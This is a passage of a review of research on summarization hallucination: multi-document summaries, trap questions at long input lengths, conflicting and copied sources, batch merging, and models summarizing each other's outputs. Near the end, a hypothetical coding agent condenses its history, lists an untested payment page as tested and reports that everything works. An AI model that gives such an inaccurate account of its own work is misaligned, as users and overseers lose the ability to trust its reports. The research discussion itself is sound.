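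These rates are far higher than those for single news articles, mainly because they include much more than invented content. A bullet could also fail for being off the subtopic, repetitive or too general. The grader credited at most one bullet for each known point, and the bundles of two conversations had only two known points on the chosen subtopic. If a model wrote five accurate bullets, at least 60% of them would still have failed.

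The same feature makes the small effect of adding documents hard to interpret. In the conversations, the number of known points on the subtopic rose from two to about six as the bundles grew from two documents to ten. Surplus bullets therefore had more known points they could match, which could have hidden a rise in invention.

The researchers also read more than 700 bullets from two-document bundles to classify their errors. They found 218 errors in the news summaries produced with the ordinary request, and classed only seven as fabrications. If that proportion held throughout, even a 45% hallucination rate would mean that only slightly more than one bullet in a hundred was invented. But they found fabrications hard to identify because many were slight changes of wording, and plausible ones are the easiest to miss.

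Misrepresented details were more common, at 11% to 36% of each model's errors. Some turned one person's opinion into a general claim, much like the broad conclusions that Peters and Chin-Yee found in summaries of research. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), an earlier study of summaries drawn from many hospital notes, also found that systems distorted facts more often than they added them. About 11% of the items in those summaries were incorrect, often because the system had joined facts that did not belong together, while 4% were absent from the notes. More sources give a model more facts to join wrongly, and expectation may influence which ones it joins.

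Belem and colleagues tried to filter out bad bullets after the models had written the summaries. Some filters deleted bullets that were off the subtopic, repeated another bullet or only restated the subtopic. The most effective filter kept only the first five bullets, since later ones were more often wrong. For GPT-4o's news summaries, this lowered the hallucination rate by 6.1 points and coverage by 4.7 points. None of the filters compared bullets with the documents, so they were unlikely to catch a statement that was relevant and specific but false.

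### A subtopic that nobody discussed

Another experiment by Belem and colleagues comes much closer to testing expectation. For each of 250 bundles, they asked about a subtopic that fitted the theme but that no document discussed. Their instructions told the model twice to write "No insights found" if it found nothing relevant.

When the models should have declined, GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary up to about 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, but even on news it wrote one in about 29% of cases. Models generally became worse at declining as the number of documents grew, especially with conversations, though Llama's rate of correct refusals fell by less than eight percentage points.

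The request creates an expectation, just as "Summarize the damage and the deaths" does. If an editor asks what ten reports on a hospital merger say about waiting times, the model may write a paragraph on the subject even if no report mentions it.

However, the researchers measured whether a model wrote something, not what it wrote. The model may have invented points about the missing subtopic or listed accurate points about a related one. Many of the failures were probably the second kind, because off-topic bullets far outnumbered fabrications when the subtopic did exist. That would also help explain why models failed more often with larger bundles. Two news articles covered about three subtopics on average and ten covered about seven, so a model given ten articles had more related material to draw on.

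A summary that goes off topic and one that invents an answer both fail to follow the instruction, but the invented answer is harder to notice. An editor who asks about waiting times and gets a paragraph on staffing can see the mismatch, but may not notice that a reported rise in waiting times was invented, because it appears to answer the question.

Grading the content of the summaries would show how often each happened. Researchers could also test whether expectation plays a role by comparing missing subtopics that the documents make likely with ones they make unlikely. If a model often wrote about waiting times but seldom about the hospital's art collection, the likelihood of the subtopic would be the better explanation. If it wrote about both equally often, the cause would more likely be a general tendency to avoid reporting that it had found nothing. All five models have since been superseded,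 so their rates are weak evidence about current models.

### From 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

A more recent and much larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), asked models questions about documents instead of requesting summaries. Roig tested 35 open-weight models, processing about 172 billion tokens in all. A program generated the documents by filling in templates from a database, so Roig knew every fact they contained. Some were trap questions about something that appeared in none of the documents, or about a detail that a particular document left out.

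The table shows how often six of the models invented an answer to a trap question. Each figure is the model's lowest rate across four randomness settings, so the rate in ordinary use would often be higher.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
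| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |

At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 invented answers to the traps least often of all 35 models, while the median model invented answers to about a quarter of them. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested had rates above 10%. GLM 4.5 could not take inputs that long, so the best possible rate at that length may be below 10%.

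Input length affects how often models invent answers, but the size of the effect varies widely between models. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next were equally reliable at 32,000 tokens, so a short test would not have distinguished them, but at 200,000 tokens one invented answers almost seven times as often as the other.

The increase is compatible with the small effect Belem and colleagues found, because their inputs were short. Ten of their news articles came to about 8,600 tokens. Roig's smallest input would hold about 37 such articles, and the largest about 230.

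A model that is good at finding facts may still invent an answer when a fact is missing. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air each correctly answered about nine in ten questions whose answer was in a single document. But on the trap questions, whose answers were missing, Llama invented answers 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%. A benchmark that only checks whether a summary includes the main facts could therefore rate the two equally, although Llama is far more likely to make up missing information.

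The rates probably overstate how often the same models would add an event to a summary. A trap question, like the requests for a missing subtopic, presupposes that the answer exists, while a neutral request such as "Summarize these reports" doesn't. Roig also didn't vary how likely the invented answers were, so the study can't show that expectation produced them. The tests date from around Christmas 2025, include no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and predate newer open models such as Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4.

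### Sources that disagree

Belem and colleagues used documents that never contradicted each other, which is unusual for a large collection of real reports. When documents disagree, a short summary has to report the disagreement, present only one side or blur the difference.

*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical accounts, calls the third outcome a hallucinated consensus. For example, if one source reports 15,000 casualties and another reports 1,500, a model that averages them would write 8,250, a number neither source gives and probably nobody believes. The researchers got better results when they prompted the model to preserve the conflict, particularly in saying which source made which claim.

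When sources conflict, models can also report one version without mentioning the other. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark of workplace questions, includes a case in which a memo schedules an event for 28 October and a website notice moves it to the 29th. An answer that gives only the 28th scores zero, while one that reports both dates and the rescheduling gets full credit.

Sources can differ without contradicting each other. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) distinguishes conflicting sources from those that give compatible parts of an answer, which a model should combine rather than present as a debate. *ConflictRAG* (2026) handles real conflicts according to their cause. Its system presents all differing opinions with their sources, but if facts have changed over time, it prioritizes the latest source and notes what changed.

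Expectation could affect any of these decisions, since the evidence no longer settles them. For example, a model might keep whichever casualty figure seems more normal for a battle of that size. None of these studies tests this directly. Researchers could do so by adapting the factory-fire test, using one version where the background makes the first figure more plausible and another where it favors the second.

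### Copies of one report

Repetition creates a different problem. Suppose ten newspapers reprint an agency report that a dam has burst, while a local paper that sent a reporter says it has held. These eleven articles come from only two sources, and the local paper is better placed to know. Simply counting articles would still favor the burst by ten to one. If everyone also expected flooding, the copies and the expectation would reinforce the same mistake.

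*ConflictRAG* includes agreement among sources as one of five criteria for choosing between contradictory claims, and acknowledges that this may favor an incorrect majority. The paper reports that the criterion contributed only 2.1% to accuracy, so the system did not depend heavily on it. But that figure is an average over the test questions, and the criterion could still do harm when most of the documents repeat the same error.

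A summary can make the problem worse by describing the copies as confirmation. If ten newspapers copied one report that a dam had burst, the summary can accurately say that "ten newspapers reported" it, but not that "ten sources confirmed" it. To avoid this error, the model has to detect that the reports share an origin, which may be difficult if the newspapers rewrote the original.

Models also have trouble with the simpler task of identifying which points appear in more than one document. Belem and colleagues asked for only the points that at least two documents mentioned, because information from several sources is more trustworthy. Hallucination rates rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points for news and 4.2 for conversations. In the hand-checked news summaries, roughly 60% to 65% of each model's errors were points that only one document contained. A reader who assumed that every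 listed point was corroborated would have been wrong about many of them.

### Early news that later reports correct

The first reports of an accident often get the number of deaths wrong, and a summary based on them goes out of date. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamSum, a benchmark of such cases. Its 3,000 invented timelines start from real news stories and include later updates that overturn earlier claims. In one timeline, about battery fires in Australia, the number of fires rises from 1,800 to 2,140 and the number of deaths from three to eight. Most of the test cases involve a revised number or a reversed outcome.

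Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model, first summarized the early half of each timeline. The researchers then compared two ways of updating that summary with the rest of the timeline. In the first, the same model wrote a new summary from the full timeline. In the second, a detector marked the words in the old summary that looked outdated, software blanked them out, and a second model filled in the blanks using the full timeline, leaving the other words unchanged.

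| Summary | Support from the full timeline (0 to 1) | Share of the old summary changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from early reports | 0.54 | None |
| Repaired | 0.69 | 31% |
| Rewritten | 0.86 | 87% |

One of the researchers also checked ten cases by hand without knowing which method had produced which summary. The original summaries contained an average of 3.7 outdated claims, the repaired ones 1.7 and the rewritten ones none. Repair tends to fall short when a correction changes the whole story. If police release a suspect and arrest somebody else, replacing the name leaves the first suspect's motive and history in the summary.

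However, rewriting scored lower than repair on a set of everyday dialogues, where the second half seldom contradicted the first. The support score was 0.85 for the original summaries, 0.88 after repair and 0.83 after rewriting. The researchers also used GPT-5.6 Terra as a checker, and it counted 0.33 new unsupported claims per repaired dialogue summary and 0.49 per rewritten one. Each new draft can introduce unsupported claims, so rewriting makes most sense when much of the old summary is wrong.

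The researchers scored support with the same automatic measure they had used to select the StreamSum cases, which may exaggerate the differences. The timelines are also short, at about 465 tokens, and present the updates in order. A small model left no outdated claims in the ten rewritten summaries, which is encouraging, but a real collection would be harder. Its reports may have no dates, and it may contain nine copies of an error and only one correction. The benchmark also doesn't compare expected corrections with surprising ones. A model might more readily accept a death toll that rises after a disaster, which fits the usual pattern, than one that falls to zero.

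### Summarizing in batches

When documents are too long for one input, software can divide them into batches, have the model summarize each batch, and then have it combine the summaries. This process may take several rounds. Ou and Lapata (2025) warn in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that this method can amplify hallucinations.

When a model merges batch summaries, it has the summaries but not the documents, so it can't check a claim that was fabricated in an earlier step. Omissions also become harder to interpret. If harbors are missing from the summary of ten storm reports, they may have been undamaged, the reports may not have covered them, or the model may have left them out to save space.

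Experts disagree about whether summarizing documents in batches and then merging the summaries does more harm than good. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the method for reducing hallucination, because each step has a shorter input with less irrelevant material. Belem and colleagues also suggested trying it. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) notes that every merge carries some risk of adding or losing information, and that the order of merging affects how often this can happen. If software adds 30 batch summaries to a running summary one at a time, it may rewrite the earliest text 29 times. Merging them in pairs takes five rounds, so any given text is rewritten at most five times.

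Ou and Lapata compared batch-and-merge with a single pass on US court documents, averaging 156,000 tokens, and recent books, averaging 133,000. They used two sizes of Llama 3.1, a model family that newer ones have replaced. The scores below run from 0 to 100. "Source support" measures how well the source backs up the summary, and "expert overlap" measures how closely the summary's facts match those in an expert-written one.

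| Measure | 8B, single pass | 8B, merged | 70B, single pass | 70B, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source support, court documents | 79.3 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 76.3 |
| Source support, books | 60.7 | 55.8 | 57.9 | 57.8 |
| Expert overlap, court documents | 42.7 | 45.5 | 41.5 | 48.2 |
| Expert overlap, books | 33.2 | 37.8 | 35.2 | 42.2 |

Merging noticeably lowered source support for the small model but barely lowered it for the large one. A second measure of source support showed almost no difference for either model. Merged summaries were closer to the experts' summaries in every case, partly because the single pass cut off input beyond the models' 128,000-token limit and so missed the end of many documents. The results are therefore only weak evidence that merging amplifies hallucination, and the large model gained more in coverage than it lost in faithfulness.

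Giving the model some of the original text when it merges summaries seems to help. The researchers checked summaries of one novel by hand and found that 59% of the claims were correct after ordinary merging and 60% after a single pass. When the model also received key sentences from the book at each merge, 73% were correct. With only the key sentences and no batch summaries, 49% were correct. A few claims account for these differences, since this was a single book, but combining key sentences with batch summaries also did better in the automatic comparison with expert summaries.

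Whether batches are worth using probably depends on how badly a model handles long inputs. Roig's results suggest that GLM 4.6 would benefit greatly from shorter inputs, since it invented answers to 7% of trap questions at 32,000 tokens and 70% at 200,000. Qwen3 Next's rate rose only from 7% to 10%, so the additional steps could easily do more harm than good.

### Thirty batches and one expected event

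A small risk in each batch adds up. Suppose a model summarizes 300 reports on a hurricane in 30 batches of ten. No report mentions looting, but people often expect it after a hurricane, and each batch summary has a 2% chance of adding it. If the batches are independent, the chance that at least one summary mentions looting is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

The final summary will be wrong less often than that, because a merge omits most details. If the merge had a one-in-four chance of keeping each mention of looting, the risk of a wrong summary would be about 14%. But a model may be more likely to keep a mention of looting than one of a blocked drain, because looting is a more striking claim.

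An obvious precaution is to accept an event only if at least two batches report it. The chance that two or more batches add looting is

1 − 0.98³⁰ − 30 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁹ ≈ 12%

The rule removes nearly three quarters of the risk, but 12% is still high for an event that never happened.

The same rule works far better against random invention. Suppose each batch still has a 2% chance of inventing something, but the invention is equally likely to be any of 100 events. The chance that a given batch invents a given event is then 0.02%. There are 435 possible pairs of batches, so the chance that any two invent the same event is about

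100 × 435 × 0.0002² ≈ 0.2%

A model that summarizes similar reports in two batches is unlikely to invent the same random detail twice, but it could add looting to both summaries because both sets of reports make looting seem likely. The agreement between the summaries shows that looting is likely, which was already clear, but is much weaker evidence that any report mentions it.

The two-batch rule could protect even less than this, because the risk may not be 2% for every hurricane. Suppose that the reports on one hurricane in ten describe empty shops and absent police, and that each batch of those reports has a 20% chance of adding looting, while the chance is zero for the other nine hurricanes. The average is still 2%. The chance that at least one batch adds looting is now only about 10%, but the chance that two or more do is 9.9%. The rule therefore excludes almost none of these errors,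 because a context suggestive enough to cause the error in one batch nearly always causes it in another.

The rule also removes true events that appear in only one batch. If a single reporter discovered that the hurricane had broken open a prison wall and that no prisoner had left, the rule would delete that story. Surprising events are especially vulnerable because other batches are unlikely to add them by mistake. An editor who relied on agreement alone could therefore produce a summary that included the looting but left out the prison story.

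## What happens when models summarise each other's summaries?

Merging batch summaries creates a short transmission chain. Longer chains can form without anybody planning them. For example, one company's model condenses a news report, another rewrites the result for a newsletter, and a third uses the newsletter to answer a reader's question. Researchers have studied such chains by having models play telephone. They have shown clearly that details disappear along the way, but they have seldom checked whether models also add events that nobody reported.

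### Stories from the human experiments

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT-3, a model since retired, material from five earlier studies of people. The model favored the same kinds of content that people do: details that fit gender stereotypes, negative details, information about social relations, threats, and things that defy biology. According to *From Storytelling to Facebook*, the standard length for human chains of this sort is three tellers, which is enough to reveal such preferences. That study used two versions of each story that differed in one detail. For example, only one version of a story about a hospital outbreak traces the disease to contaminated feces.

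ChatGPT-3's five preferences included one for details that fit a stereotype, which are expected, and one for details that defy biology, which are surprising. It therefore did not simply keep whatever was most predictable. The experiments also measured which details lasted, so they provide little evidence about what the model might have added.

*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* argues that, because models learn from text people put on the internet, a model with the same preferences suggests that those preferences exist in ordinary human culture and not only in the laboratory. Alternatively, the model may have been trained on the earlier studies, since their stories were already published.

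### Rephrasing, imitating and continuing a text

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps on six models, all now superseded, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. They started from 20 texts written by people and gave each chain one of three tasks: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it.

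At every step, the researchers measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. They then fitted a straight line that predicted the final value from the starting value:

final = a + b × initial

If b is close to 0, chains end in nearly the same place wherever they start. Perez and colleagues call that place an attractor. Its position is a / (1 − b), and its strength is 1 − b. Very small changes at each step can produce a strong attractor. In the earlier wind-speed model, b would be λ⁵⁰, so even careful tellers with a λ of 0.95 would produce an attractor of strength 0.92.

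Freer tasks had stronger attractors. Continuing a text pulled it furthest from its starting point, taking inspiration from it pulled it less far, and rephrasing pulled it least. A model that continues a story is supposed to write something new, so losing the original isn't an error. Rephrasing is the closest of the three tasks to summarizing, so its weaker pull is more relevant here.

Over the chains, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer. Testing only one step could be misleading. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B at first wrote less toxic versions than Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. None of the four measures shows whether the texts kept their facts.

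### A hundred translations

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, did check facts. They used small models, which have since been superseded, to translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts came from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then judged how much of each version the original supported.

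With Llama 3.1 8B, news stories translated through Thai lost accuracy more than four times as fast as those translated through French. When the researchers combined both languages and two models in one chain, the factual score fell to 0.063 out of 1 by the tenth round.

One of their examples includes an invented event. In the original story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus is fined $50,000 because a rock fell from it. By the 50th, a rock has hit the bus, the bus has received compensation, and there has been an explosion. By the 100th, the bus has become a small car, but the explosion remains.

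An explosion fits a road accident, so expectation may have added it. But falling slabs don't make a bus more likely than a lorry, and ordinary translation mistakes could have caused both changes. The researchers chose this case as an illustration and did not count how often the models invented an event.

They also tested two ways to limit the damage, each on 30 news stories. One was to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At a temperature near zero, stories translated through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, while at 1.0 accuracy kept falling. This is probably because a model with almost no randomness soon reaches a version that it translates the same way every time. Any error made before that point stays in the text.

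Models also preserved more when instructed not to add, omit or change any detail than when instructed only to translate. Rephrasing chains lost facts too, although more gradually, so translation was not the only cause.

### One news story, 100 times over

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city called Riverside, whose council voted to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. They marked 26 details to track, including names, dates, figures, quotations and hedges. Gemini 3.0 Flash, since replaced by newer versions, then passed the story along 100 separate chains of 100 steps. At each step, they prompted the model to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent.

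On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the text changed much less. By the end it was about 50 words long.

| Kind of detail | Share surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Place (Riverside) | 100% |
| Organization (the City Council) | 50% |
| Dates | 35% |
| Vote count (6–3) | 30% |
| People's names | 25–50% |
| Percentages, quotations, hedges, claims and durations | Under 25% |

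Allport and Postman's tellers also lost details quickly and then settled on a short version that hardly changed. But they worked from memory, while Gemini could read the previous version, so forgetting does not explain its losses. The instruction to give the important parts explains many of them. Anyone following it would probably leave out that the announcement in the Riverside story came on a Tuesday, and Gemini was given it 100 times. The 34% survival rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model fails to report something it should.

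Few real chains have 100 steps, so the order in which details disappeared is more useful. Half of the hedges were gone after one step, and the other kinds of detail in the table's last row lasted one to three steps. This loss is fast enough to affect a summary of a summary. However, the evidence comes from one story with only one place, two quotations and two hedges. A story whose main news was the doubt might keep its hedges much longer.

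Ghafouri and Ferrara also conclude that chains remove attributions. Another of their experiments supports this, although they did not track attributions in the library story. The experiment used a text that presented three views on how organizations should handle personal data, with phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes". After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views remained on average. The text increasingly described a framework with several parts instead of a disagreement between people. The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed some views that Gemini had reworded.

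In a further experiment, four arguments about a policy shared space in the same text. Arguments that readily occur to people, such as housing costs in a debate about zoning, kept 25% of their key terms. Less obvious ones, such as the effect of zoning on car emissions, kept 14%. When each argument went down a chain alone, the difference was small or absent. Overall, arguments for and against the policy kept almost the same share of their key terms.

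This is the closest the study comes to showing an effect of expectation. A text that keeps the obvious arguments and drops the others becomes more predictable, even if the model invents nothing. But the obvious arguments were also the ones people find more persuasive, so Gemini may have kept them because they seemed more important.

### Certainty and emotion

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious called the link "speculative", and the most confident called it a "mathematical fact". Their certainty, on a scale from 0 to 10, initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten were near 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had shrunk from 4.8 points to 0.6.

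The cautious versions became more certain and the confident ones less so. If the evidence on sweeteners is moderately good, both changes may have made the text more accurate. They still made it less faithful to the source, because readers of the final version can no longer tell whether the original writer was nearly sure or only guessing.

Emotion faded as well. The researchers wrote several social media posts about leaving a job that gave the same facts but expressed different feelings. The most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale, and the next most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50. They also tested posts that each expressed one emotion, and asked a model to name the main emotion in later versions. At the end of every chain, they asked Gemini to share the text with a human reader.

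| Original emotion | Still the main emotion after 100 steps | After the rewrite for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Asking a model once to write for a person changed anxiety and anger far more than 100 steps between models did. Over half of the anxious posts became mainly hopeful. A manager who reads a model's summary of staff complaints could therefore get a much more cheerful picture than the staff intended, even after only one step. But the same request barely changed the number of details in the library story.

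Ghafouri and Ferrara contrast this muting with the way people amplify emotion. Allport and Postman's tellers sometimes made a scene more violent, for example by having the man with the razor brandish it. But much of the research Ghafouri and Ferrara cite for the contrast is about which articles and posts people share online. People can spread an angry post widely without making its wording angrier, so the difference between people and models may be smaller than it sounds.

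The results also seem to conflict with Acerbi and Stubbersfield's, in which ChatGPT-3 favored negative and threatening content. Both could be right, because a model can keep the fact that a hospital is dangerous but state it without alarming language. The two studies also used models released years apart.

### What readers noticed

For each kind of text, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people. Some read the original and the others read a version that had gone through 100 steps and the final rewrite. Readers of the original library story answered four factual questions correctly 81% of the time, compared with 42% for readers of the later version. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who opposed the plan.

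Readers noticed some of what was missing. They rated the late version of the library story as less informative. A text about a controversial campus speaker seemed much less balanced to them, and its fairness score fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7. The emotional posts seemed less genuine.

The sweetener texts were an exception. Readers found the late versions more credible than the originals, whether the original was cautious (4.42 against 3.78 out of 7) or confident (4.31 against 3.42). This suggests that a chain can make a text more convincing without adding evidence. But the researchers had deliberately made the originals too cautious or too confident, and it is reasonable to prefer something in between. They did not ask how credible the library story was, so the study does not show that people trust a chain's output more than an ordinary news report.

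### How a forecast can become an event

The library story contains several things that have not happened yet. The mayor has said she will sign the measure, construction is due to start in January, and the city expects to finish by September 2026. In an invented chain, the last of these could change as follows:

1. The city expects to complete the renovation by September 2026.
2. Riverside library renovation: $4.7 million, completion September 2026.
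3. Riverside completed a $4.7 million library renovation in September 2026.

The second version is shorter and not false, but dropping "expects to" leaves unclear whether the completion is a plan or a fact. The third model therefore has to guess. Cities usually finish the libraries they start, so a model writing in 2027 may put the completion in the past tense, which would be an expectation-driven confabulation made possible by the missing words.

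Omitting who made a claim can have a similar effect. In the story, a councilman who voted against the plan argues that the budget is likely to increase. If a summary leaves out "the councilman argued", his warning reads like the reporter's own finding. A later model might then write that costs have risen.

Ghafouri and Ferrara warn of this danger, which they call certainty inflation. They found that hedges disappeared almost immediately, while the facts those hedges qualified often lasted. But the claims they tracked, such as the complaint about an unrealistic timeline, disappeared just as fast as the hedges. If a model drops the councilman's warning about rising costs completely, the summary doesn't present his forecast as something that happened. The sweetener experiment also shows that chains can weaken strong claims.

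None of these chain experiments measured how often models reported a planned event as having happened. Ghafouri and Ferrara concluded that Gemini deleted details without replacing them, because the texts got much shorter while their overall meaning stayed fairly similar. Neither text length nor overall similarity of meaning would reveal a change from "will sign" to "signed".

For a first estimate, researchers could read the 100 final versions of the library story from the existing chains and count how many say that the mayor signed the measure, that work began or that the libraries reopened. As in the factory-fire test, a second version of the story, in which the city has run out of money, would help show whether expectation was responsible.

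### How much comes from the instructions?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviews 576 studies in which groups of models act out social behavior, and argues that many of the results come from what the researchers told the models to do. In one study of fake news, the prompt told the models to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the average share of models that ended up believing the news fell from 56% to 33%.

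The paper also reran a telephone-game experiment from *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). That study compared models with simulated humans, based on earlier research, on several well-known biases. In the original telephone game, the models' instructions were to pass on each message "as accurately as possible".

The replication used GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, in chains of 15. It ran 100 chains with the original instruction, 100 with no instruction about accuracy, and 100 with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. A program measured how similar in meaning each message was to the first one.

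Here the instruction to be accurate had masked the rumor pattern. Without it, messages drifted from the original significantly faster, at a rate not significantly different from that of the chains told to be inaccurate (P = 0.079). That value is not far from the usual threshold of 0.05, so it does not establish that the two conditions were the same. GPT-3.5 may also have been bad at being inaccurate on purpose. The program scored only similarity of meaning, so the result does not show whether events were added to any message.

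*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the prompt that doesn't ask for accuracy as more natural. It may be closer to everyday use, since people often ask for a summary without mentioning accuracy. But the original prompt matched the human experiment better, because Allport and Postman told their tellers to be as accurate as possible, and people still lost most of the details.

The paper raises another objection, which also applies to Perez and colleagues. Their models only reworded a text they were given, whereas people remember a story and retell it in their own way. This is a good reason not to treat such chains as a simulation of human rumor. It matters much less to an editor who wants to know what a series of models will do to a news report, because those models will also be given the previous text.

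Models may also recognize the experiment. When the researchers showed six 2026 models the instructions from the 576 studies, the models correctly identified what was being tested 65% of the time. A model that recognizes the telephone game may garble the message because the game is meant to produce garbled messages.

Chains generally change a text less when the instructions are more restrictive. The translation prompts, the three writing tasks and the GPT-3.5 replication all support this. The exception is Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy led five of six models to make broad claims about medical research more often. An instruction that names the errors to avoid, as the strict translation prompt did, may be safer than a general request to be accurate.

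### Agents that summarize their own history

An AI agent working on a long task can produce more text than fits into its input. *The PIMMUR Principles* distinguishes agents that keep this history word for word, those that save it elsewhere and search it when needed, and those that keep a structured record of the current state. Many agents condense the history when space runs out and continue from the summary. Doing this repeatedly creates a transmission chain in which the model passes messages to itself.

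Repeated summarising can turn plans into events, and an agent's history is full of plans. Suppose a coding agent writes "Next, test the payment page". One summary shortens this to "payment page: test", and the next summary lists the page as tested. The agent then moves on without testing it and reports at the end that everything works. The false entry would look ordinary to both the agent and its user, because testing normally follows writing the code.

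Small risks add up over repeated summaries, as they did with the hurricane batches. In an invented example, an agent has 20 unfinished steps, and each summary has a 1% chance of wrongly marking each step as done. If the errors are independent and the steps remain unfinished through five summaries, the chance of at least one false entry is about 63%.

The telephone experiments can't supply the real rate because their models received no new information between steps and could not go back to the original. A coding agent constantly sees new results and can usually open the file or run the test again, so it can correct a mistake in ways that Gemini could not with the library story. It may also have instructions to keep finished and unfinished work separate. But an agent that believes it has already tested the payment page has little reason to check.

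These errors should be easier to count than errors in news summaries, because the software can log every command the agent runs. Researchers could compare each "done" entry in a summary with the log, without relying on another model's judgment. They could also check whether false entries are more common for routine steps than for unusual ones.

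## What in a language model pulls a summary toward the expected?

Each word of a summary depends on both the documents and the patterns the model learned from other text. A likely event can enter the summary when the documents give too little evidence against it. Researchers have proposed that this pull could be strengthened by a request that assumes an answer exists, training that rewards guesses, mistakes earlier in the same text, and weaker use of the source near the end of a long output. They have tested the effects of earlier mistakes and of suggested answers by planting them. The evidence on rewards and long outputs is less direct, and few of the experiments used summaries.

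### Source and habit in a single word

If D is the documents, s is the summary so far and w is a possible next word, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | D, s) ∝ P(w | s) × P(D | w, s)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is how often w follows such text in general. The second is how well the documents fit a summary that continues with w.

Suppose a summary has reached "Easthaven lost its", and that in general the next word is "power" 50% of the time and "ferry" 1% of the time. If a report clearly says that the ferry stopped, it might fit "ferry" 500 times as well as "power", which makes "ferry" 10 times as likely to come next. If the report mentions only "interrupted services to the island", it might fit "ferry" just 10 times as well, which leaves "power" 5 times as likely.

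A model doesn't calculate these two factors separately, so nobody can measure them directly. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, estimated their influence by removing the article. They used BART, the same early summarizer that invented nationalities from names. For each token of a finished summary, they compared the summarizer's prediction with those of two systems that were given only the summary so far. One was the same summarizer without the article, and the other was BART before it was trained to summarize. If both made nearly the same prediction as the full system, the article had contributed little. The table gives the results for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

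| Which system came close without the article? | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Neither, so the prediction needed the article | 69.6% |
| Both | 17.6% |
| Only BART before summary training | 2.5% |
| Only the summarizer | 2.1% |

The remaining 8% or so fell between these groups. Prepositions and words such as "the" made up half of the second group, which also included the ends of familiar names, such as "Nations" after "United". In a summary about the London mayoral election, BART, without seeing the article, gave "Khan" a 99% probability after "Sadiq". The last group reflects patterns in the training summaries, 0.5% of which began with a phrase about a series of letters from African journalists.

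The 69.6% does not measure faithfulness, because a word can count as needing the article even when the model fills it in from training. In the same election summary, "Cameron" counted as needing the article because its probability was only 1% without it. But showing the summarizer a single word of the article, "minister", raised that to 90%. The summarizer had learned in training to associate that word with Cameron. The guess was right in 2016, but the same association could put Cameron into the summary of an article about a later prime minister.

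In another summary, the dressage rider Charlotte Dujardin was retiring after the Rio Olympics, but in the article it was her horse. The model needed two sentences of the article to make this mistake. Riders' retirements are probably reported more often than horses', so expectation may have contributed to the error, but Xu and Durrett did not test this.

### A request that assumes an answer

The wording of a request can also strengthen a habit. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) uses this effect to explain false premises. In its example, mentioning "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely, whether or not that is the right answer. A request to "summarize the damage and the deaths" could similarly make a model more likely to include whatever usually accompanies deaths in a storm report.

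Belem and colleagues found that models often wrote something when asked about a subtopic no document discussed, but their experiment had no neutral request for comparison. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tests suggestion more directly, though not with summaries. Seven open models answered difficult multiple-choice questions after a conversation that already contained wrong answers, either from the user or from the model's own earlier turns. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those errors.

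The experimenters had picked the wrong answers at random, so the models were not just repeating mistakes they were already likely to make. Seeing an answer also made the models more confident, even when the answer was wrong. However, the 75% is a share of the wrong choices, not of all choices, so it doesn't measure how often a suggestion misled a model.

### Rewards for guessing

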